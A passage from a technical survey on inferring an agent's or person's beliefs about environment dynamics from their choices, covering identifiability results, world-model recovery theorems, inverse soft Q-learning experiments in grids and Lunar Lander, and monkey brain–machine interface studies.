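### What no number of tasks reveals

In reality the observer does not know the value functions, because they depend on the belief. This causes the ambiguity described in the previous section. A belief T produces the same behaviour as B under every reward r(s, a) if (I − γTₐ)M = I − γBₐ for every action, where M is an invertible matrix that maps the constant vector to itself. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) derives the same family from a different kind of data. Batra proves that if the observer knows the best actions for every possible reward r(s, a), two sets of dynamics are indistinguishable exactly when such a matrix links them. If every next-state probability is above zero, the family has |S|(|S| − 1) dimensions, which is 1/|A| of the dimensions of an unrestricted belief.

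For softmax behaviour, |S| − 1 known-reward tasks are enough to reduce the possibilities to this family, provided their value functions meet the spanning condition. Suppose another belief T reproduces the behaviour in all of these tasks, with value functions Vᵢ′. By the spanning condition, exactly one matrix M maps each Vᵢ to Vᵢ′ and the constant vector to itself. Subtracting the equation above for B from the same equation for T gives (I − γTₐ)M Vᵢ = (I − γBₐ)Vᵢ in every task. This also holds with the constant vector in place of Vᵢ, so (I − γTₐ)M and I − γBₐ are equal and T belongs to the family. The observer can then predict the person's behaviour under any reward r(s, a), so more tasks of this kind provide no further information.

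An example shows how different two members of the family can be. One person believes that a move works 90% of the time and otherwise drops them in a random cell. Another believes that a move works 9 times in 19, or 47% of the time, and otherwise leaves them where they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, these two people behave identically in every task whose reward depends on state and action. The second expects to travel more slowly, which makes distant rewards less attractive, but never expects to lose any progress, and the two effects cancel. (M multiplies each value function by 1.9 and subtracts 0.9 times its average over all cells.)

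Rewards that depend on the whole transition, r(s, a, s′), can distinguish these two people. The observer could offer a bonus for jumping from one corner of the grid to the opposite one, which only the first person thinks possible. Batra proves that the best actions for all rewards of this form determine the next-state probabilities in every state with at least two actions. A prize just for arriving in a cell does not help, because it is equivalent to a reward for being in that cell, apart from discounting.

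The observer can also identify the person's beliefs if it is already sure of their beliefs about one action. For example, if it is sure that the person understands what waiting does in every state, it can use the soft Bellman equation for waiting to find the value function of each task with known rewards. Then |S| − 1 suitable tasks determine the person's beliefs about all the other actions.

### A grid with 49 cells

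On a seven-by-seven grid with four moves, each task supplies 49 × 3 = 147 log odds if we ignore the edges and any cells where a task ends.

| Restriction on the belief | Unknown numbers | Minimum number of known-reward tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,408 | 64 |
| None, but ignoring differences that no reward r(s, a) reveals | 7,056 | 48 |
| The person only confuses actions, differently in each cell | 588 | 4 |
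| The person only confuses actions, in the same way everywhere | 12 | 1 |

If every task is to reach one particular cell, there are only 49 possible tasks, fewer than the 64 in the first row. An observer could invent more, for instance by rewarding two cells at once, but would learn nothing from them, because once 48 of the tasks meet the spanning condition, no task with a reward r(s, a) can reveal the rest of the belief.

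The last two rows use a restriction that Reddy and colleagues propose. They suppose that the person knows what each move really does but is confused about which command produces which move:

B(s′ | s, a) = Σₐ′ P(s′ | s, a′) f(a′ | s, a)

f(a′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to command *a* having the effect that *a*′ really has. With four actions, each command has three free numbers, so each cell has 12. If the confusion is the same in every cell, there are only 12 in total, and one task provides more than enough measurements. The restriction also usually removes the ambiguity due to M, because changing M tends to put some believed probability on cells that no real move reaches.

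The formula works only if the observer knows P and is right about the kind of mistake the person is making. It covers someone who thinks left and right are swapped, but not someone who thinks moves sometimes land in a random cell.

These minimums can also be too low. If the single goal is in the top left corner, going up and going left are about equally good from most cells, so the data hardly show whether the person mixes up those two commands. Only moves made in the top row and the left column, where one of the two commands runs into a wall, tell us much. Two or three goals in different directions are safer than one.

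### Tasks with partly known rewards

Often the observer knows the form of the reward but not its weights, such as how much the person cares about speed compared with fuel. Let N = |S|(|A| − 1) be the number of log odds per task, and let *d* be the number of free parameters in the belief. Suppose there are n₀ known-reward tasks and n₁ tasks with *k* unknown weights each. The measurements can cover the unknowns only if

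n₀N + n₁(N − k) ≥ d

A task with unknown weights thus contributes *N* − *k* measurements to the belief. Rawat and Rust state that recovering a parametric reward requires *k* < *N* when the observer knows the dynamics, so a task at that limit, where *k* = *N*, leaves no measurements for the belief. In the two-button example, *N* and *k* are both 1, so tasks with an unknown reward contribute nothing.

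In a larger problem, a few unknown weights add little to the number of tasks needed. In the grid, with a different confusion in each cell and three unknown weights per task, each task contributes 144 measurements, and the minimum rises from four tasks to five. With no restriction on the belief and an unknown reward for each of the 49 cells, counting gives a minimum of 96 tasks, but the previous section showed that no number is enough. Counting can therefore rule out a design, but showing that a design works takes something like the rank test. The rank test misses reversals, and including one task with a known reward is often the simplest protection against them.

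### People who always take the best action

So far the observer has relied on noise in the person's choices, because how often someone picks the worse action shows how much worse they think it is. A person who always takes the action they think is best reveals only how they rank the actions. If such a person wants X and always presses left, the observer learns that they think left is more likely than right to give X, but chances of 0.9 and 0.1 fit as well as 0.51 and 0.49. Making X worth more or less does not help, because the person keeps pressing left.

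To measure the gap, the observer has to compare it with a known quantity. Suppose X is worth 2 more than Y, and the observer adds a known bonus for pressing right. Someone with a believed gap of 0.8 presses left as long as the bonus is below 1.6 and presses right once it is higher. Each choice halves the range of possible gaps, so ten tasks locate the gap to within about 0.001. Batra's theorem shows that, in general, the best actions under all rewards r(s, a) reveal exactly how much better one action is than another when the same policy follows both. Perfect choosers therefore reveal as much as noisy ones in the end, but the observer needs far more tasks because each choice shows only whether a gap is above or below a certain value.

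### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, uses goals that include such a comparison. Each goal is a sequence of events to bring about, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of success, without discounting. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

Suppose the observer wants to know *p*, the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

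- take action *a* now, then go to *s* and try *a* there *n* times, reaching *s*′ at most *k* times;
- take a different action *b* now, then make the same *n* tries, reaching *s*′ more than *k* times.

After the first action, the agent cannot influence the count, which follows a binomial distribution. Its first action therefore shows which outcome is more likely. The agent takes *b* when *k* is small and switches to *a* once *k* is large enough. The switch comes at the median of the distribution, which is close to *np*, so a switch at *k*\* gives an estimate of (k\* − ½)/n for *p*.

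For example, let *p* be 0.3 and *n* be 10. The chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The agent takes *b* when *k* is 2 and *a* when *k* is 3, so the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25.

Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the error. Let the depth D of a goal be the number of steps in its sequence, so that *n* tries need a depth of 2n + 1. Let δ be the failure rate, which means that on every goal up to depth D the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then the behaviour determines an estimate of *p* whose error is at most

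√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((D − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With a probability of 0.5, no failures and a depth of 51 (25 tries), the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best one, the bound rises only to 0.14. Lowering the bound to 0.01 requires much longer goals, with a depth of 5,001.

Finding the switch among the 26 possible values of *k* takes about five goals if the observer halves the range each time. At five goals each, the 9,408 free probabilities of the 49-cell grid require about 47,000 goals, compared with 64 or fewer tasks in the softmax count. But the softmax count assumes unlimited data in each task, whereas here the observer needs only one choice per goal.

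Immediate goals, which require the agent to be in one of certain states after its next step, reveal nothing about the probabilities (Theorem 2). To achieve such a goal, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. If all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, so any record of choices is compatible with any value of *p* from 0 to 1. This argument assumes the agent can break ties in any way. A softmax person who thought two actions had the same effect would choose them equally often, which is why the two-button example reveals a gap even though its outcomes are immediate.

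Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience. Each agent learned a model by moving randomly, then planned optimally with that model. The algorithm had no access to the agents' models. The average error of the recovered probabilities, compared with the true ones, was as follows.

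| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the conditions of Theorem 1 did not hold, but the algorithm still worked well on average. Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals hardly reduced the error, but training the agents more did. The remaining error probably came from the agents, because the algorithm was recovering their beliefs, and many of those were wrong after 500 steps.

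### Competence and false beliefs

A person with a false belief does not meet Theorem 1's condition of competence in the real environment. For example, someone may believe that the left button gives X 90% of the time when rewiring has reduced the rate to 10%. Offered 25 tries with *k* = 12, this person bets on getting X more than 12 times. That bet has less than a one in a million chance of succeeding, while the other option is almost certain to succeed. The failure rate is practically 1, so the bound no longer restricts anything.

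The same choices do reveal the belief if the person chooses well given what they believe. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent is near-optimal under its own model, the theorem holds for that model and the algorithm recovers it with the same error bound. The person in the example would switch at *k* = 23, which gives an estimate of 22.5/25 = 0.9, exactly matching their false belief. This version assumes that the person reasons correctly from wrong premises, instead of assuming that they are competent in the world. The observer needs only the first action, so they can stop the trial before the person sees any outcomes that might correct the belief.

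Both versions still require a known goal, a limit that *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview written for mathematicians, also notes.

### Two extensions from 2026

The original theorem covers agents that choose without randomness and see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For agents that randomise, the observer looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to take *a* than *b*. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. With a probability of 0.5, no failures and 25 tries, the error is at most 0.18 instead of 0.1.

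The same bound holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in. After the first action, the agent can succeed as often as possible by moving at random, but it must know the odds of goals that refer to states it cannot observe. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

A third result makes the goals much simpler. Written out in full, the either-or goal with 25 tries lists 2²⁵ sequences of outcomes, about 34 million. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as reaching *s*′ once or missing it several times in a row. If *p* is 0.3, the agent prefers one success to four misses in a row (a 24% chance), but prefers three misses in a row (34%) to one success. These two choices show that *p* is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. A person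 could also understand such a bet, but would struggle to understand the original goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the assumption that one failure rate covers all goals. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and its choices depend only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate exceeds any level below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, by asking the agent to choose between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *n* tries. If the transition passes and δ is below one half, the error is at most

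1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For 25 tries, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, this comes to 0.019. A 10% failure rate raises it to 0.055, and 0.031 of that remains no matter how many tries there are. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a task depended on uncertified ones.

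This certificate is of limited use for finding false beliefs, because the test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, and passes only transitions where the agent's choices are consistent with that probability. A failed test might indicate a mistaken belief, but Lu and colleagues caution that it could equally reflect poor planning. They also prove that if an agent does badly at every goal in some set, the same behaviour would be nearly optimal under some false model of the environment. An observer who assumes that people plan well can therefore explain any such failure by a false belief, even when bad planning caused it.

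### Predicting behaviour after the environment changes

Even a fully recovered belief may not be enough to predict what an agent does when its environment changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can conclude about an agent's decisions in other environments, assuming the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it is observed.

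The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and recovery. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen but predict different results for these patients. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of them and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's past behaviour does not show which model it uses, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prefer. The observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

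Data from more environments narrow such ranges. But if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The ranges also widen when the observer is unsure of the AI's goal. If the AI cares about its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good, the guaranteed lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

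Known-reward tasks have the same limit, because they change what the person wants but not the environment's mechanisms. They can reveal how likely the person thinks each next state is after each available action, but not why the person thinks so. Those reasons can determine what the person will expect once someone alters one of the causes.

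## Fitting one belief to demonstrations from many tasks

In principle, an observer can infer a person's dynamics belief from tasks with known rewards, but doing so from a limited record of choices requires an algorithm. Reddy and colleagues introduced the first general one, inverse soft Q-learning. It fits a single belief to demonstrations (recorded attempts) from several tasks at once, and the observer then uses that belief to infer what the person wants in new tasks. The method recovered false beliefs accurately in simulations, but there is less evidence from people, and it is less direct.

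### Inverse soft Q-learning

The observer knows the reward rᵢ(s, a, s′) of each training task and has a record of the person's states and actions. The unknowns are the belief B and the long-run values Qᵢ, with a separate Qᵢ for each task because each task has its own reward. The algorithm looks for values that make the recorded actions probable and that also follow from the known rewards under a single belief:

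minimise Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ −log πᵢ(a | s), subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action

The inner sum runs over the states and actions recorded in task *i*, and πᵢ is the softmax policy that Qᵢ implies. The quantity δᵢ is the soft Bellman error, the amount by which Qᵢ fails to satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ B(s′ | s, a) [rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

B has no index *i* because all tasks share it. Without the constraint, any Qᵢ that matched the observed action frequencies would be a valid solution, and the choices would reveal nothing about B.

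With 49 tasks on a grid of 49 cells and four actions, there are 9,604 constraints. Reddy and colleagues replace them with a penalty and minimise

Σᵢ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ −log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σₛ,ₐ δᵢ(s, a)²

where ρ sets the weight of the penalty. A computer adjusts B and all the Qᵢ together in small downhill steps, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate belief. In the grid experiment ρ was 0.002, so a Bellman error of 1 at one state and action adds only 0.001 to the total, whereas a recorded action that the model thought 5% likely adds 3.0. The choices therefore largely determine the differences between Q values, and B has to fit around them.

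In the two-button example, suppose the observer knows that X is worth 2 more than Y, the log odds of pressing left are 1.6, and the fit starts from the belief that both buttons do the same thing. Fitting the recorded presses moves Q(left) − Q(right) towards 1.6, but the starting belief implies a difference of 0, which leaves a Bellman error. Widening the gap between the believed chances of getting X from each button shrinks the error, which reaches zero when the gap is 0.8. The fit is the same even if somebody has rewired the buttons, because the objective does not use the outcomes that followed each press.

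The penalty multiplies B by Vᵢ, and both are unknown, so it can have several local minima. The optimizer may stop at a poor one even when the data would identify the belief. The counting arguments don't cover this problem, but a simulation with a known true belief tests for it.

### Continuous states and restricted beliefs

In a grid, a computer can add up the penalty over every state. Positions and speeds are continuous and take infinitely many values, so Reddy and colleagues compute the penalty only at a sample of states and actions, which they collect by acting at random in the real environment. They also make the belief deterministic, meaning that the person expects exactly one next state after each action. This reduces the sum over next states to a single term. A neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units represents each Qᵢ.

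Both changes have drawbacks. Random actions may seldom reach the states that matter most, such as hovering just above a landing pad, and the penalty enforces the Bellman equation only where there are samples. A deterministic belief can describe someone who expects the wrong result, but not someone who is unsure what will happen. Reddy and colleagues mention averaging over several sampled next states as an alternative.

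The method can also use the previous section's restriction to confusions between actions, in which case the computer fits the confusion probabilities f(a′ | s, a) instead of B.

### Using the fitted belief in a new task

To infer the reward in a new task, the observer holds the fitted belief B fixed and runs an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method with B in place of the true dynamics. Reddy and colleagues use maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the same softmax choices and searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The observer does not need to know anything about the new reward in advance.

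A machine can also help the person without inferring a reward at all. When the person gives command *h* in state *s*, the machine works out which next state the person expects and carries out the action whose real result comes closest:

a = argminₐ′ KL( B(· | s, h) ‖ P(· | s, a′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If someone presses "left" to go left but the button actually moves them down, the machine carries out whichever command moves them left. This works only if some real action does roughly what the person expects. If the fitted belief is wrong, the machine will also override correct commands.

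### Simulated users with scrambled controls

The simplest test uses the seven-by-seven grid from the previous section, with one task for each of the 49 targets. Every action moves a simulated user one cell, with no randomness. The user receives a large bonus for hitting the target, a large penalty for leaving the grid, and small rewards for getting closer to the target. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

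Reddy and colleagues simulated two kinds of mistaken user. One mixed up the four controls in the same way everywhere in the grid, and the other mixed them up differently in different parts of it. Both chose nearly optimally given what they thought the controls did. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations per training task, and the number of training tasks ranged from 1 to 49. The researchers measured how accurately the fitted belief predicted the next state the user expected, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

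Accuracy rose with the number of training tasks, as expected from the argument for using many tasks. The belief was much easier to learn for the user whose scrambling was the same everywhere. Limiting the belief to confusions between actions helped with this user, but had mixed effects with the user whose scrambling varied across the grid. Reddy and colleagues connect the mixed results to how far the second user's belief was from reality. But both users only confuse actions, so the restriction does not exclude either one's true belief. The mixed results more likely come from difficulty in finding the best fit.

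The 49 targets are fewer than the 64 known-reward tasks that counting requires for an unrestricted belief. These users are a favourable case, though, because they think that every move has one certain result. The previous section described a family of beliefs that produce the same behaviour under every reward r(s, a), each obtained from B with a matrix M. For these users the family contains only B. To see why, write M⁻¹ as I + E, where every row of E sums to zero, and let sₐ be the cell the user expects to reach from *s* with action *a*. A rival belief then gives any other cell *s*′ the probability

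E(sₐ, s′) − E(s, s′)/γ

This cannot be negative, so E(s, s′) is at most γ E(sₐ, s′). From any cell, the user can keep moving forever without entering s′, and each move multiplies the bound by γ, so E(s, s′) cannot be above zero. Rows that sum to zero and have no positive entries contain only zeros, so there is no rival. If we ignore the edges and the cells where a task ends, 48 suitable tasks determine such a belief completely. The belief of a user who thought that moves sometimes fail could be harder to determine, and the experiment did not include such a user.

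### A user who ignores inertia

The continuous test uses a mistake known from psychology, where people tend to neglect inertia when judging how objects move. A simulated user steers a point to a target in a square one unit wide, using four arrow keys. Each press changes the point's velocity by 0.01 per step, and the point keeps moving until another press slows it down. The user thinks that each press moves the point by 0.01 and that it then stops. If the user holds the right key for ten steps, they expect the point to move 0.1, but it moves 0.45 and is still travelling at 0.1 per step. On their own, such users swing the point back and forth around the target or send it out of the square.

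The experiment used 49 targets with 1,000 demonstrations each, and the algorithm computed the penalty on states from 500 random runs. The belief model had eight coefficients between 0 and 1, describing how position and velocity depend on the previous position, the previous velocity and the key pressed. The algorithm recovered all eight correctly, including 0 for how much velocity carries over and 1 for how far a key press moves the point directly. With help based on this belief, the user tended to go straight to the target.

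The restriction to confused actions would have failed here. In the real system, a key press affects only the velocity, so the next position is the same whichever key the user presses. No mixture of the real keys' effects can therefore describe a belief that the keys move the point directly. The eight-coefficient model succeeded because its designers had included the coefficients that the user was wrong about.

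### Inferring rewards from a mistaken user

The experiment closest to the purpose of the shared-belief assumption uses the grid again, with controls scrambled in the same way everywhere. The observer must infer a reward for each cell from the user's misguided attempts. Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of handling the dynamics: assuming the user knows the true dynamics, using the belief they had fitted with inverse soft Q-learning, and estimating the belief and reward jointly with a variant of the method of Herman and colleagues. They then computed a policy for each inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward it collected, over ten random tasks with ten seeds each.

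Inferring rewards by assuming the true dynamics was ineffective. Using the fitted belief led to accurate rewards, while joint estimation did much worse, though still better than a random policy. The fitted belief did better because the known-reward tasks constrain it, and a method that estimates everything from tasks with unknown rewards has no comparable constraint. Inverse soft Q-learning also usually fails without known rewards.

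Other simulations support the claim that misjudging a person's beliefs about the world leads to errors in the inferred reward, but they do not test fitting one belief to many tasks. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), the simulated person underestimates how often moves go wrong, and the error in the inferred reward grows with the difference between the person's actual policy and the one the observer's model predicts.

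The score in the grid measures whether an inferred reward leads to good behaviour, not whether its numbers are right. This is sensible because the grid has the same ambiguity as the alternating day and night states described earlier. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move goes from dark to light or from light to dark, so adding 5 to the reward of all dark cells does not affect any choice while the task continues. This experiment cannot detect such an error, which would matter in a new environment where the person could stay in one place.

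The simulated user in this test also had, by design, the same wrong belief in the training tasks and the new tasks. The results therefore show that the method works when the shared-belief assumption is true, but not how quickly its performance worsens when the assumption is only approximately true.

### People playing Lunar Lander

To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game had six actions and nine possible landing sites, each of which served as a task. Twelve participants, nine men and three women with an average age of 24, learned the rules and practised for 9 to 18 rounds. Each then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the experimenters varied which came first. The 45 rounds without help supplied five demonstrations per site.

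Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The researchers could run the physics but had no formula for it, so they drew 100 random combinations of settings and used the algorithm to assign each a probability. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so for the reported result they searched over game speed alone and kept the rest at their defaults.

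The best-fitting belief was that the game runs more slowly than it really does. This is consistent with how people played, as they seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground. With help, participants landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and the rate of actions rose from 18 to 84 per minute, which made it easier to keep the craft stable. Participants also rated their agreement with statements about the game, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

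| Statement | Average without help | Average with help |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |

The last row weakly supports the assumption that the belief does not change, since participants on average did not feel they improved during the rounds that supplied the demonstrations.

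Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the fitted belief with what these participants actually believed about the physics, so the better landings are only indirect evidence that the fit was right. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly would also crash less in a craft that responds more gently. The study had no comparison in which the machine simply slowed the craft down, so it cannot separate these explanations. Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding.

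Players may also have misjudged the craft's current state. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) describes another Lunar Lander experiment, in which the machine estimated how each player interpreted the tilt indicator, then exaggerated the indicator to compensate. Players kept the craft more level, although the machine did not change their commands. Some of the poor flying may therefore come from false beliefs about the current state, and it would be a mistake to explain that part by false beliefs about the dynamics.

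Another difficulty is that the rewards treated as known may not match what participants wanted. The researchers used a reward with penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site. Participants had learned the rules, but they may not have cared about speed as much as this formula assumes. Someone who does not mind a fast descent can look like someone who thinks the game is slow. In the two-button task, suppose the observer thinks X is worth 2 more than Y, but the person values it at only 1 more. If the true belief gap is 0.8, the log odds are 0.8, so the observer infers a gap of 0.4. The observer then infers every preference in later tasks to be twice as large as it is.

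The study also does not establish how much beliefs differ between people. The machine helped each participant using a belief fitted to the pooled play of all earlier participants. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a belief to each participant's own play and confirmed that it matched the pooled one. But they searched over only one setting, so the fits could capture few individual differences. They say the largest belief model in their continuous tasks had seven parameters, one fewer than the point-mass model's eight coefficients. They add that larger models would need better ways of choosing among beliefs that fit equally well.

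The human study tested whether a fitted belief can improve control, but the participants' rewards in new tasks were never inferred. All the evidence that a fitted belief can improve reward inference therefore comes from simulated users.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

Neuroscientists had fitted a single false model to movements towards many goals before inverse soft Q-learning existed. They used a brain–machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into cursor movements. The interface is especially useful because the experimenter chooses the true dynamics and records every signal that drives the cursor. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, applied this approach to one monkey whose goals they knew. They jointly estimated the monkey's model of the cursor, its moment-by-moment predictions and the delay in its visual feedback.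 The fitted model differed from the true dynamics and explained the neural signals significantly better than the true dynamics did.

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, extended the work to two rhesus monkeys and 16 targets around a central starting point. The cursor followed a linear rule,

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

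where xₜ is its position and velocity, uₜ is the activity of tens of neurons, and A, B and b are constants (so B here is a matrix and not a dynamics belief). The monkeys were skilled: they succeeded in nearly 100% of trials and took less than a second on average. The researchers assumed that each monkey planned with a rule of the same form but with its own constants, and that it always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was. They then looked for the constants that best fitted this assumption.

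Several targets matter here for the same reason as in the grid. With only one target, say to the right of the centre, a model in which the cursor drifts right whatever the neurons do would explain almost every movement. A constant drift cannot point towards 16 targets in different directions.

The fitted models accounted for about 65% of the errors in the cursor's direction, 70% in one monkey and 59% in the other. The researchers tested the models on trials not used for fitting, 5,908 from one monkey and 4,577 from the other. When the cursor took a roundabout path, the neural activity often pointed straight at the target, according to the models. The models also explained a problem with speed. The monkeys intended to hold the cursor steadier before a movement, and to move it faster during one, than the device allowed.

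A model chosen to make the monkeys look competent might do so by fitting noise. To check this, the researchers simulated monkeys that understood the cursor correctly but had neural noise matched to the real recordings. In the simulation, errors were larger under the fitted models than under the true rule, the opposite of what they found in the real data. When they scrambled the part of the neural activity that did not affect the cursor, the fitted models no longer explained the errors. These checks make the evidence for a false internal model considerably stronger than in the Lunar Lander study, though it still depends on the assumption that the monkeys aimed straight at the target.

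The researchers could not explain the errors when they replaced the neural activity with the cursor's velocity. Under the true rule, many different commands from the monkey produce the same velocity. The equivalent in Lunar Lander would be recording how the craft moved but not which thrusters the player fired. An observer looking for a false belief therefore needs a record of the person's commands, because the results alone may not show what the person was trying to do.

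In 36 experiments with one of the monkeys, the researchers changed the cursor rule partway through, so that some neurons pushed the cursor in new directions. They re-estimated the monkey's internal model from a moving window of 48 trials. The model was stable before the change, moved towards the new rule afterwards, and moved back when the original rule returned, but it never completely matched either rule. A single belief described the monkey well under familiar conditions, but pooling trials from before and after the change would have mixed different beliefs. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) models how a person's internal model changes with experience instead of assuming that it is fixed.

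Reddy says the most promising application of this work is brain–computer interfaces for patients who have lost motor function. A device could use the fitted belief to infer the movement a patient intends and then produce it. But the patient would also be learning from the device, so the device would probably have to keep re-estimating the belief, as the researchers did with the monkey.

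## Estimating the belief and the rewards together

Inverse soft Q-learning requires tasks with known rewards, and an observer may have none. The observer can instead estimate the belief and the rewards together from the same choices. Many combinations of belief and reward fit those choices equally well, so each method needs a further assumption to pick one. Several of these assumptions fail when the person's belief is badly mistaken, which is the case that matters most here.

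### Sharing a whole planning procedure

Shah and colleagues model the person as a planner, a procedure that takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. They assume that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so tasks share more than a belief about the dynamics. The planner may include a false belief, such as that moves never slip, and other biases, such as impatience. Since the environments may differ, the tasks share a rule that turns the true dynamics into the believed ones. If the environment never changes, this rule produces a single belief B, as under the shared-belief assumption. Shah and colleagues call their own assumption strong, since people may use different rules of thumb, and so have different biases, in different tasks.

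Assuming the same planner for every task does not rule out the reversed reward described earlier, because a planner that minimises reward, paired with the negative of every reward, fits all the tasks at once. If the rewards in some tasks are known, the observer can rule out this planner by seeing the person approach places known to be good. The other remedy is to assume that the person plans almost optimally.

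Both remedies need a planner that a computer can adjust. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation. It passes values from each cell of a grid to its neighbours, here for ten rounds. Its weights can act as transition probabilities, so it could in principle learn a false belief. The predicted policy changes smoothly with both the weights and the rewards, so the computer can fit either one to the observed policies while holding the other fixed.

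Algorithm 1 first fits the weights to 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses the fitted planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent in 7,000 tasks, then uses that planner to make a first guess at the unknown rewards. Finally, it adjusts the weights and rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies. In this last step, only the starting point keeps the planner close to optimal, because gradient descent tends to settle on a good fit near where it began.

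### Five simulated biases

The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven cells that carried rewards or penalties. Their moves sometimes slipped sideways. Only two of the five biases were false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident agent overestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result, and took short routes past penalties. The underconfident agent underestimated that chance and took long detours.

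The other three agents understood what their moves did. Two of them gave extra weight to nearby rewards, so their preferences could reverse as a small reward came near. The "naive" one did not foresee this reversal, so it had a false belief about its own later choices, while the "sophisticated" one planned around it. The third agent was myopic and planned only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues added an optimal agent and made a noisy version of each of the six using the softmax model, for a total of twelve.

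They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much true reward the resulting plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network under the assumption that the agent was either optimal or noisy. They also tried an exact planner, which solved a soft Bellman equation accurately but did not account for bias.

| Simulated person | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming noise | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
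|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Optimal, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
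| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than training the network on either fixed assumption. But using an approximate planner lowered the scores. For the optimal agent, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the two algorithms scored about ten points less. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That fairly describes the results for agents without noise. With noise, the exact planner's score fell to 8.7% for two of the agents in the table, presumably because it was designed for a different amount of noise. Its overall average was below that of both algorithms.

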